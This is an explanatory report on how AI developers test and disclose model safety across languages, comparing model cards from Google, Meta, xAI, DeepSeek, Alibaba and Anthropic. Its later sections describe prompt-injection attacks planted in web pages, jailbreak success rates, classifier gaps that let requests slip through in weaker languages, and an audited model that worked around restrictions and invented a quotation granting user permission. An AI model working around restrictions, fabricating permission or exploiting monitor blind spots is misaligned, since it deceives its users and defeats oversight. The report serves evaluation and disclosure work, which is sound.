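Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Its newest flagship is Gemini 4 Argon, the only Gemini 4 language model in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. The index dates Argon's card to October 13, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The multilingual figures below come from shorter cards for the Gemini 3 family, published between December 2025 and August 2026, and may not hold for Argon.

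Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a Multilingual Safety result of -0.48 percentage points, where lower is better. Google describes the test as an "automated safety policy evaluation across multiple languages". The score is presumably the change in the share of answers that break Google's policies, which would mean the model broke them slightly less often than Gemini 3.6 Flash did. Google doesn't give the rate for either model, the number of prompts or the number of languages. It refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its evaluation approach.

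A change is hard to interpret without a starting point. A fall of 0.48 points would remove four-fifths of Gemini 3.6 Flash's bad answers if the model gave them 0.6% of the time, but only about 2% of them if it gave them 20% of the time.

The cards also include a "Text to Text Safety" score. Google doesn't state the language of that test, but the separate multilingual row suggests it is mainly in English. The table compares changes in the two scores for three models, in percentage points. A plus sign means the newer model did worse.

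| Newer model | Compared with | Text to Text Safety | Multilingual Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | -3.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | between +0.1 and +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | -0.48 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (first row) reports that the model improved by 3.1 points on the general text test and not at all on the multilingual one. Google may have made the model safer in English without the improvement reaching other languages. But the multilingual score may also have been too close to zero to fall further, or the two tests may use different kinds of prompts. These explanations have very different implications for someone writing to Gemini in Hindi, and knowing the actual rates, not just the changes in them, would help to tell them apart.

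If the scores are failure rates, the changes imply some minimum rates, because a rate can't fall below zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash must have failed at least 3.1% of the general text test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a further fall of 3.9 points compared with Gemini 3 Flash, so Gemini 3 Flash must have failed at least 3.9% of the version used in May 2026. For the multilingual test, the same reasoning shows that Gemini 3.6 Flash failed at least 0.48% of the time, but gives no upper limit.

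Adding up the changes from one card to the next doesn't work either. Google DeepMind warns that it keeps improving its evaluations, so the figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Google could have added or dropped test languages between two releases, and the later card wouldn't show it.

Many of these changes may also be too small to distinguish from chance. Google expects its automated scores to vary but publishes no margins of error. If Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash both failed about 5% of the time, Google would need roughly 16,000 prompts per model to distinguish a difference of 0.48 points from chance, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the difference would be well within the margin of error.

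Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor "across both safety and tone", but both text scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* got slightly worse. Google called the increase in the general text score "non-egregious", and a tenth of a point is no cause for alarm, but any improvement in safety must have come from another test.

Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, proposes that an outside reader should be able to trace a safety claim back to measured behaviour, and onward to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Google's multilingual result does not meet the first part of this standard, because Google reports that the behaviour changed but not what the behaviour was.

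### Refusals, reviewers and red teams at Google

A model can improve its Multilingual Safety score by refusing more often. Google has a separate over-refusal test but doesn't report its results by language. Gemini 3.7 Flash did 0.84 points worse on that test than its predecessor. The model may have become more cautious in some languages, which would also explain its better multilingual score, but its worse result on the general text test is evidence against this.

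Google's staff also check the answers that the automated graders flag. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, they found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. But they check only flagged answers, so they won't see a harmful answer in Tamil, for example, if the grader misses it.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't name the languages used in human red-teaming, which specialist teams outside the model's development team carry out. The card doesn't give the launch thresholds for child safety but reports that the model met them, and that it did as well as or better than Gemini 3.6 Flash on content policies generally. It lists multilingual performance among the abilities Google evaluated, but none of the benchmarks in its results table is a multilingual exam. Google puts additional benchmarks on a separate methodology page.

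In its annual responsibility update, Google (2026) says it phases its global expansion to allow time for safety considerations in different languages and regions. This could involve a lot of testing that never appears in a model card. A list of languages with launch dates and test results would let outsiders see how the policy works in practice.

Google has been criticised before for short model cards. Fortune reported that a governance expert had called the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in 2025, meager. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. The expert worried that specialised versions might then go without separate results, even though further training can change a model's behaviour a lot. However, Google has continued to give Flash models their own multilingual row, so readers don't have to assume that a result for Pro also applies to Flash.

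### Meta listed the languages it would support

Meta made its commitments about languages in the documents for Llama, its family of open-weight models. It intended the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, for use in English and treated other languages as out of scope. Three months later, the model card for Llama 3.1 listed eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama 4, released in April 2025, supported those eight plus Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese.

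The models could write in many more languages than that. Llama 4's training data included about 200 languages, of which Meta supported 12. Meta said in the Llama 3.1 card that the model might produce text in languages that hadn't met Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. It strongly discouraged developers from building chatbots in those languages without further training and safeguards of their own, and made developers who used unsupported languages responsible for doing so safely. The card gave no figures for the thresholds, so outsiders couldn't tell how close Indonesian, for example, had come to qualifying in 2024.

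The lists also depended on the type of input. For Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta supported the same eight languages for text but only English for prompts that combined text with an image. Thai, for example, was supported only in prompts without an image.

Meta published more about its results by language than Google or xAI did in the cards discussed here. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the research paper that accompanied Llama 3.1, charts violation rates and false refusal rates separately for the eight languages. It includes results for the largest model with and without Llama Guard, Meta's safeguard classifier. Meta's researchers concluded that safety learned in English didn't readily transfer to other languages and that they needed good safety data in each one, which gave the company a practical reason to limit its promises to languages it had worked on.

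A list of supported languages is useful partly because developers can see which languages are missing. Nobody can tell whether Google tested Vietnamese, because it names no languages. Meta left Vietnamese off its list for Llama 3.1, so developers knew that it didn't vouch for the model in that language. Meta may have run tests and been unhappy with the results, or never have run any.

But the list didn't restrict what the model could do. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 and write to it in Indonesian, and it would answer. The warning was aimed at developers who read documentation and cared about safety, and it did nothing to stop someone who deliberately chose a language in which the model was less likely to refuse harmful requests. That matters more for open-weight models than for products like Gemini, because Meta can't monitor a copy running on someone else's computer.

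Llama 4's list had some large gaps, omitting Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian. Anthropic tests Claude with harmful requests in three of those four, but its seven languages don't include Thai, Tagalog or Vietnamese, which Meta supported. Listing a language is also weaker evidence than publishing test results for it. Fortune noted that safety experts had also criticised Llama 4's model card, which was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

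Meta's current models belong to a different line from Llama, called Muse Spark, and Samadi mentions a separate Safety & Preparedness Report for it. We can't tell from the Llama lists which languages Meta supports or tests in Muse Spark, or whether it still sets a threshold for each one.

### xAI named six languages and then found an error

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) describes the company's refusal test as several thousand harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI also discloses that the results in its earlier cards came from the English prompts alone because of an error in the evaluation settings.

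The mistake affects the results in two earlier xAI documents. The August *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) introduced the refusal test, and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reused it a month later. The prompts in the other five languages contributed nothing to the refusal results in either card. xAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, since outsiders had no obvious way to find the error.

The episode is a good argument for publishing results by language. If xAI had reported one row per language, five of the six rows would have been empty, and someone would probably have noticed before the first card came out. A merged figure looks the same whether it comes from six languages or one. Any company that runs a multilingual prompt set and publishes only the total could have the same kind of error.

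xAI warns that the corrected results aren't directly comparable with the old ones. It could have learned something by running Grok 4 again on the full set. The difference between the English-only score and the six-language score for the same model would have been a direct measure of how much worse, or better, its refusals were outside English.

The refusal set includes every official language of the United Nations except French. It has no Hindi or other Indian language, and no low-resource language. Where xAI lists the six languages, it doesn't say whether people or software translated the prompts, or whether native speakers wrote some of them from scratch.

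xAI reused the set for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. Each test is a single harmful request, and an automated grader marks the answer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 for plain requests and between 0.00 and 0.02 when the requests come with jailbreaks. It merges the languages.

A rate of 0.00 is low enough to be reassuring about all six languages. Before rounding, it could be just under 0.5%, so if each language had the same number of prompts, even the weakest would fail less than 3% of the time. The upper jailbreak figure of 0.02 is less reassuring because it could be as high as 2.5% before rounding. Under the same assumptions, one language could then fail almost 15% of the time.

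xAI probably has enough prompts to settle the matter. Even 3,000 prompts divided equally would give 500 for each language. At a true failure rate of 2%, the margin of error for one language would be a little over one percentage point.

The near-perfect score also reflects the kind of request in the test, which xAI says measures willingness to assist with serious crimes, such as making child sexual abuse material. Refusing these requests is easier than deciding how much to tell a drug user about safer injection, the sort of case that lowered Claude's score. xAI trains Grok 4.20 on both harmless and harmful requests to help it distinguish them, but a test with only harmful prompts can't show whether the model refuses harmless requests in Japanese.

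The six languages apply only to this refusal set. xAI also uses an input filter, a classifier that looks for restricted biology and chemistry questions before Grok answers. For Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3% of the restricted biology questions and almost none of the chemistry ones. When the questions included a prompt injection, text meant to trick the system, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. xAI reports these results by subject and type of attack, but not by language. If the filter is weaker in Arabic than in English, Grok itself would have to refuse the extra questions that get through, on the subjects where a failure could do the most damage.

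xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, has released newer models since Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) dates from July 2026, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* followed in August. The SWE-Bench Multilingual test in the Grok 4.5 card is another coding test. The six-language record runs from November 2025 to April 2026, and xAI may have changed its tests since then.

### The three companies compared

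The table leaves out Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Spark, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Their absence isn't evidence that the companies tested these models only in English or named no test languages.

| Model | Date of document | Languages named | Type of test or commitment | Results by language or merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | None | Automated policy test in "multiple languages" | Merged, and only as a change from Gemini 3.6 Flash |
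| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None beside the result | Automated policy test in "multiple languages" | Merged, and only as a change from Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | None beside the result | Automated policy test in "multiple languages" | Merged, and only as a change from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese | List of supported languages | The list gives no rates |
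| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | List of supported languages, with tests of violations and false refusals | By language, in the research paper |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Same refusal set as Grok 4.1 | Single harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks | Merged |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian | Single harmful requests | Described by xAI as "true multilingual results" |
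| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | August and September 2025 | English, according to xAI's later correction | Single harmful requests | English only |

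## What do Chinese and European developers report?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in 2025 that it had tested its R1 model for safety in 50 languages. In the documents covered so far, no American developer reports sending harmful requests in close to that many. But DeepSeek reported the test in a paper about R1 alone, and its technical report on its V4 models lists no safety section. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has published scores by language for a safeguard classifier. Moonshot AI's launch post for its newest Kimi model is mostly about the model's abilities.

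### The newest models

Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 16, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba removed training data aimed at boosting attack skills, kept data for defensive work such as fixing software flaws, and added safety training against CBRN risks. These training measures don't show how the model answers a harmful request in Chinese or Arabic. Alibaba published a multilingual result in its June 2024 launch post for Qwen2, which gave combined rates of harmful answers to jailbreaks translated into "multiple languages".

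Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report. Most of the post lists benchmark gains, but one section explains how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The company removed cyber-related data from training, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

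Removing a skill from a model works in every language, whereas a refusal learned in English may not carry over to others. For example, a model that can't write a working exploit can't write one when asked in Tagalog. But this only works for skills a company is willing to give up. No company will remove a model's ability to write persuasive emails, even though the same ability can be used to write scams.

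*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a preview of the V4 models, lists a section on Chinese writing in its table of contents but none on safety. DeepSeek may well have run safety tests. It says in a general description of its methods that it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming, but gives no languages or results. In 2025, DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, relayed a report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks and kept the details private. Experts told the outlet that Chinese companies say little about such risks partly to protect market confidence.

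Some results for V4 come from Concordia AI, an outside organisation. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The published summary doesn't name the test languages. This omission matters most for manipulation, because a model needs fluent Indonesian to persuade someone in that language.

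DeepSeek's next model cards may contain more detail. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that under a policy the company published on December 3, 2026, each card must state which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. Under the policy, DeepSeek also compares each new model with the strongest existing open-weight model in four risk areas, and weaker models face fewer checks. If DeepSeek made that comparison only in English and Chinese, it could apply fewer checks to a model that was the most persuasive open-weight model in Indonesian.

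The French company Mistral, the main European developer of open-weight models, released its first chat model in 2023 with a note that the model had no moderation mechanisms. In November 2024, it launched a separate moderation classifier, which it said it had trained in 11 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. This list of training languages doesn't report test results, and both the note and the classifier announcement predate Mistral's current models.

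### DeepSeek's test in 50 languages

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Nature published the paper about it that September. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a safety report that describes a multilingual test.

DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of harm, such as drug crime, privacy violations and workplace ethics. They translated these 560 questions into English, then used a language model to extend the set to 50 languages, with people helping to correct the output. They translated every question into the most common languages but only a sample into the rest, for a total of 9,330 questions.

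That total is too small for most of the languages to have had all 560 questions. If ten did, for example, they would make up 60% of the test, and the other 40 would average about 93 questions each.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, and the score was the percentage of possible points. A model that refused everything would score 80%. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time on a sample from the Chinese and English test, but gives no agreement figure for the other languages.

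DeepSeek tested its own models with and without what it calls a risk control system. The system compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, which checks the answer against written rules. The system can then retract the answer.

The table compares the published scores for 50 languages with scores for Chinese and English alone. The Chinese and English scores are calculated from the rates of unsafe answers and refusals that DeepSeek published for those two languages, using the same point values.

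| Model | Chinese and English | 50 languages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 75.2% |

V3 without risk control scored more than five points lower across the 50 languages than in Chinese and English. The scores of R1, Claude and GPT-4o hardly changed, though 25.2% of R1's answers in Chinese and English were already unsafe.

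The risk control system worked about as well across the 50 languages as in Chinese and English, adding roughly 12 points to R1's score in both cases. This is surprising for a system that starts with a keyword list, but DeepSeek doesn't say whether the list includes words from many languages. The scoring also favors a filter that refuses indiscriminately, since replacing an unsafe answer with a refusal gains four points and replacing a safe one loses only one. In Chinese and English, the system cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised its refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%.

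DeepSeek charts the scores for individual languages and counts those in which a model scored below 60%, which it calls high-risk. Without risk control, R1 had none and V3 had one, while GPT-4o had two and Claude none. DeepSeek concludes that R1 has no obvious weakness in any particular language. But 60% is a low bar, because a model that never refused could pass it while giving unsafe answers to 40% of the questions. With only 93 questions in a language, the score would also be imprecise.

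The 50-language test used questions without jailbreaks. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek combined 2,232 templates with the original Chinese and English questions, and R1's rate of unsafe answers rose to 85.9%. With risk control, the rate was 4.3%, mostly because the system refused 87.3% of the requests. DeepSeek reports no jailbreak results for the other languages.

At least part of this work took place after R1's release, because Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later. DeepSeek may have tested R1 itself earlier. The multilingual results also leave out the six smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, and those are the ones most people could run on their own computers.

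### Alibaba's safeguard classifier

In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, an open-weight classifier that labels prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Alibaba says it supports 119 languages and dialects.

The evaluation covers far fewer than 119 languages. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results on English, Chinese and multilingual benchmarks. The multilingual benchmark for prompts is RTP-LX, a public set of toxic text, and Alibaba merges 30 of the set's languages into one column called "Others". *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a rival system, lists RTP-LX scores for that column and ten named languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish, French, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Russian. That makes 40 languages, so at least 79 of the 119 have no score on this test.

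The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. They deserve some caution because they come from the rival's table, which has two different rows for the smallest Qwen3Guard model. This report uses the row that matches the stated average. Both Qwen3Guard models ran in strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe.

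| Classifier | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.2 | 85.2 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 75.8 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 61.8 | 51.6 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |

Of the four classifiers, WildGuard, from an American research institute, performs best in English but is nearly useless in Arabic, so anyone choosing a classifier for Arabic by its English score would pick the wrong one. Qwen3Guard's scores fall much less outside English, although even the larger version scores 17 points lower in Indonesian than in English.

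These scores show how well the filter recognises toxic prompts, not how a Qwen chat model answers them.

### How China's rules shape the tests

China requires companies to test chatbots before offering them to the public, which gives Chinese developers a strong reason to test in Chinese. Since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion has needed a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. The technical guide for that assessment, TC260-003, dates from February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

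The guide lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers threats to "core socialist values", including content that undermines state power or national unity, and other groups cover discrimination and violations of people's rights. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw a random sample of 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones on subjects such as Chinese history and culture.

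A Chinese chatbot has therefore usually been through a substantial test in Chinese, and the results go to regulators even if the developer publishes nothing. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they give companies no similar reason to test in Swahili.

Local policies also affect what counts as harmful. DeepSeek's risk control system checks answers for compliance with them, and its rules forbid teaching people how to bypass network restrictions. An answer about getting around China's internet controls could break those rules in any language, although most American developers wouldn't count it as a safety failure.

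Outside tests give mixed evidence on whether this makes the models safer in Chinese. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models were more likely to produce harmful content in English than in Chinese. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average difference of 21.7% in attack success between the two languages. But it also cites tests on a Chinese benchmark in which R1 handled culturally specific subjects poorly and did not adequately refuse harmful prompts. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes the benchmark as built to a set standard, so R1 did poorly even on the kind of test that Chinese rules encourage.

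### Why open weights make untested languages riskier

If Anthropic discovers that Claude gives harmful help in Bengali, it can add a filter or change the system prompt, and every user gets the fix. DeepSeek can do the same for its own website and API, but not for copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. Even if it publishes a better version, those users don't have to switch. For an open-weight model, testing before release is the developer's last chance to find languages with weak safeguards and fix the problem in every copy.

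Someone who runs R1 at home also lacks the risk control system that raised the model's score across 50 languages from 74.2% to 85.9%. The gap is still large in newer models. In Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro, guardrails improved resistance to jailbreaks by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's new policy requires open-weight candidates to be tested without these safeguards. Those tests will be most useful if they include languages in which people will use the model.

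Other developers adapt open-weight models to new languages. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese companies initially built their models on Llama, although Meta never listed Chinese as a supported language. A company in Nairobi could do the same with Alibaba's Qwen and a large collection of Swahili text. The new model would probably write better Swahili but not refuse more harmful requests in that language. Further training can also weaken refusals that the original developer tested. Alibaba can't test models that don't exist yet, so testing would fall to the company in Nairobi, which may have no safety staff.

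A developer could help by publishing its multilingual prompts and grading instructions with the weights, so that anyone who adapts the model can repeat the tests. DeepSeek's 560 questions would be a reasonable start, though a Swahili speaker would need to add questions about local harms.

Open weights make outside testing easier. Researchers can run a downloaded model in any language without the developer's permission, and their results stay valid for that version because nobody can quietly change it. Several governments have used a Mistral model this way in a joint test. If testers find that a model fails in a language, they can warn its users but can't repair the copies already in use.

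## Which safety tests are reported without any language?

Developers rarely state a language when they test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, break into a network, deceive its developer or follow malicious instructions on a web page. Almost all the languages they do name come from tests in which the model receives an everyday harmful request and a grader marks the answer. These include Anthropic's seven languages, xAI's six and DeepSeek's 50.

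Some of Anthropic's Hindi or Korean requests may well concern weapons, because it tests its seven languages across 16 policy areas and its longer conversations include biological weapons as a subject. But those requests test whether the model declines, while a capability test measures how much the model could help if it didn't decline.

OpenAI names no human language in its GPT-6 Astra card for any of the four kinds of test below. Google's multilingual score for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from a test of its content policies and doesn't cover weapons, hacking or loss of control. xAI gives no breakdown by language for its biology and chemistry filter, and Concordia AI names no languages in its summary of its DeepSeek V4 Pro tests.

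### Weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use an existing weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the few specialists needed for a new weapon. Anthropic assumes that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, has reached the lower threshold, and judges that it hasn't reached the higher one.

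Anthropic doesn't state the language of its expert evaluations or automated tests. Much of the evidence comes from experts who worked with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has its trained refusals removed. They rated its uplift, or how much it adds to what someone could do without it, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It also scored 0.58 on a virology exam with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221.

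The omission matters more for the higher threshold. Anthropic already assumes the worst at the lower threshold, so its view there wouldn't change if Mythos 5.1 were more capable in Russian. At the higher threshold, underestimating the model could lead Anthropic to the wrong conclusion. Still, the weaknesses on which it bases that judgement include a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and a Russian prompt seems unlikely to fix either. Anthropic also restricts advanced biology requests as a precaution, which reduces the potential harm if its conclusion is wrong.

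Anthropic's newest card, from November, has similar tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a result from an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, in which 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The quoted passages do not name the language used, although what people can do without a model depends partly on which scientific literature they can read.

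### Hacking

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic measures the same ability mainly with tasks that a program can score. In ExploitBench, the model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Mythos 5.1 fully succeeded in 222 of 410 runs. In a similar test on the Firefox browser, it succeeded in 245 of 250. Anthropic doesn't say which human language it used for these tests, but the omission seems fairly harmless here because the material is computer code and only the instructions would need translating.

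Fable 5.1's safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and usually pass flagged ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 would. That conclusion holds only in languages where the classifiers work. If they often missed requests in Vietnamese, someone writing in Vietnamese could reach the stronger model, and its own refusals would be the only safeguard left.

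Anthropic also reports that the classifiers got the maximum score on a set of harmful hacking requests. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, ran an automated attacker that got useful information for only two of 200 queries. Anthropic does not say which languages either test used.

### Alignment audits

An alignment audit checks a model for bad behaviour that no user asked for, such as lying about finished work or getting around restrictions. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 produced tens of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that it worked around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, the model invented a quotation in which the user gave permission.

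Anthropic names no language in its summary of the audit or in its accounts of training and internal use. In the introduction, it acknowledges limited coverage of multi-agent tasks and very long tasks, and it discusses other possible blind spots separately.

Language could affect the audit in two ways: the model might behave differently in Korean, or the monitor might be less accurate in Korean. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 to flag training transcripts in which the model reasons about how a grader will mark it, and it flagged about 5% of transcripts from alignment-related exercises at the end of training. If it missed half the cases in Korean that it would catch in English, the Korean figure would look better even if the model behaved the same in both languages.

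### Agents that read hostile text

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or editing files. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker may use a different language from the user. For example, someone who writes to Claude only in English may send Claude to a Turkish hotel site, so weak protection in Turkish can hurt people who don't speak Turkish.

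Gray Swan's benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. Given 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. The competitors may have written some attacks in languages other than English, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they did.

In a tougher test on coding tasks, Gray Swan's newest automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Probes that inspect incoming text for planted instructions cut the rate to 12.80%. If the probes did not work on Turkish text, the Turkish rate might stay close to 57%, but it could also be lower. In the test without probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, after the hacking classifier had handed it the request. A classifier that fired less often on Turkish would leave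 more requests with Fable 5.1, which resisted every attack it handled directly. Only a test in Turkish would show which effect is larger.

Anthropic also asks agents to run simulated influence campaigns, including one that uses culturally tailored messages to inflame divisions within a country. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored a median of 28.5 out of 32 on that scenario. Anthropic doesn't name the country or the language, and a high score in English wouldn't show that the model could do the same in Hindi.

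### The industry's own assessment

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 7, 2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, and that tests of CBRN and advanced hacking focus especially heavily on English. Existing multilingual projects tend to cover subjects such as hate speech and child safety.

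Government testing has a similar gap. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Testing Exercise*, experts from several countries tested models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The tests covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks.

The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons why English tests may mislead. People who want to cause harm don't all write in English, and a model's refusals may be weaker in other languages. Technical knowledge is also unevenly spread across languages, so an English-only test "may understate what a model can surface" from sources in other languages. These problems are separate, since a developer could fix every weak refusal in Russian and still not know whether the model draws on Russian technical literature.

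There is growing evidence that safety gets worse outside English, but the Forum considers it unclear whether the model, the classifiers or both are responsible. It therefore recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately. The remedy depends on the cause, since a weak classifier needs better training data, while a model that never learned to refuse in Thai needs more safety training in Thai.

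The Forum believes translation alone won't fix the tests, because the danger of an answer depends on where the reader lives. In a country with few controls on access to biological materials, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help.

The brief contains no test results of its own, and the Forum doesn't say which of its members test for CBRN or hacking in other languages. The brief is good evidence of what people in the industry think is missing, but weaker evidence of how badly any particular model performs.

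### Why these tests are hard to extend

Testing in each new language requires expertise in both the weapons field and the language. A fluent Korean speaker who doesn't know chemistry may not notice that an answer is wrong, and a chemist who relies on translation software to read Korean may not notice that the question was garbled. Either mistake could make a dangerous model look safe. The Forum recommends that weapons experts and native speakers work together on the questions and the grading.

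Experts on the same panel can score one model anywhere from 0 to roughly 3 out of 4, so a handful of reviewers per language, even the right ones, couldn't reliably detect a modest difference between Korean and English.

Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. On Anthropic's scale, a score of 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. But a simple search in English turns up far more than one in Amharic. If an English reader could have found most of a model's answer in an afternoon, the answer gives that reader little uplift, but the same answer in Amharic may give a great deal to someone who reads only Amharic. The Forum wants developers to build web-search baselines in each language they test, which means paying people to search for dangerous information without the model and recording how much they find.

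The prompts can contain details that would help an attacker, and each outside translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles them adds a risk of leaks. American export controls can also cover the technical content, limiting who may see it and in which countries. A company might therefore be legally unable to show the questions to the best reviewer for a Farsi test. A developer could reduce the risk of leaks by translating the prompts in-house with its own model, but someone with the right clearance would still have to check the result.

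These obstacles explain much of why weapons tests are reported without any language, but they do little to justify leaving languages out of alignment audits and prompt-injection tests. Developers can check whether a model lies about its work in Hindi without a weapons expert or an export licence. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program already checks whether each injection succeeded, and much of that scoring would work unchanged if the hostile text were in Arabic. Native speakers would have to write or check the attacks, but this would cost far less than recruiting a Korean-speaking virologist with a security clearance.

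### Does an English test set an upper limit?

The best argument for testing dangerous capabilities in English is that a model's abilities are largely shared across languages. Models tend to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, as OpenAI's exam scores in Yoruba suggest. If a helpful-only model can't design a new weapon in English, it probably can't in Yoruba either. An attacker who speaks Yoruba can also have the model translate, so the English result would be roughly the upper limit of what anyone could get from the model. Developers could then use their scarce experts for one very thorough test in English instead of shallow tests in ten languages.

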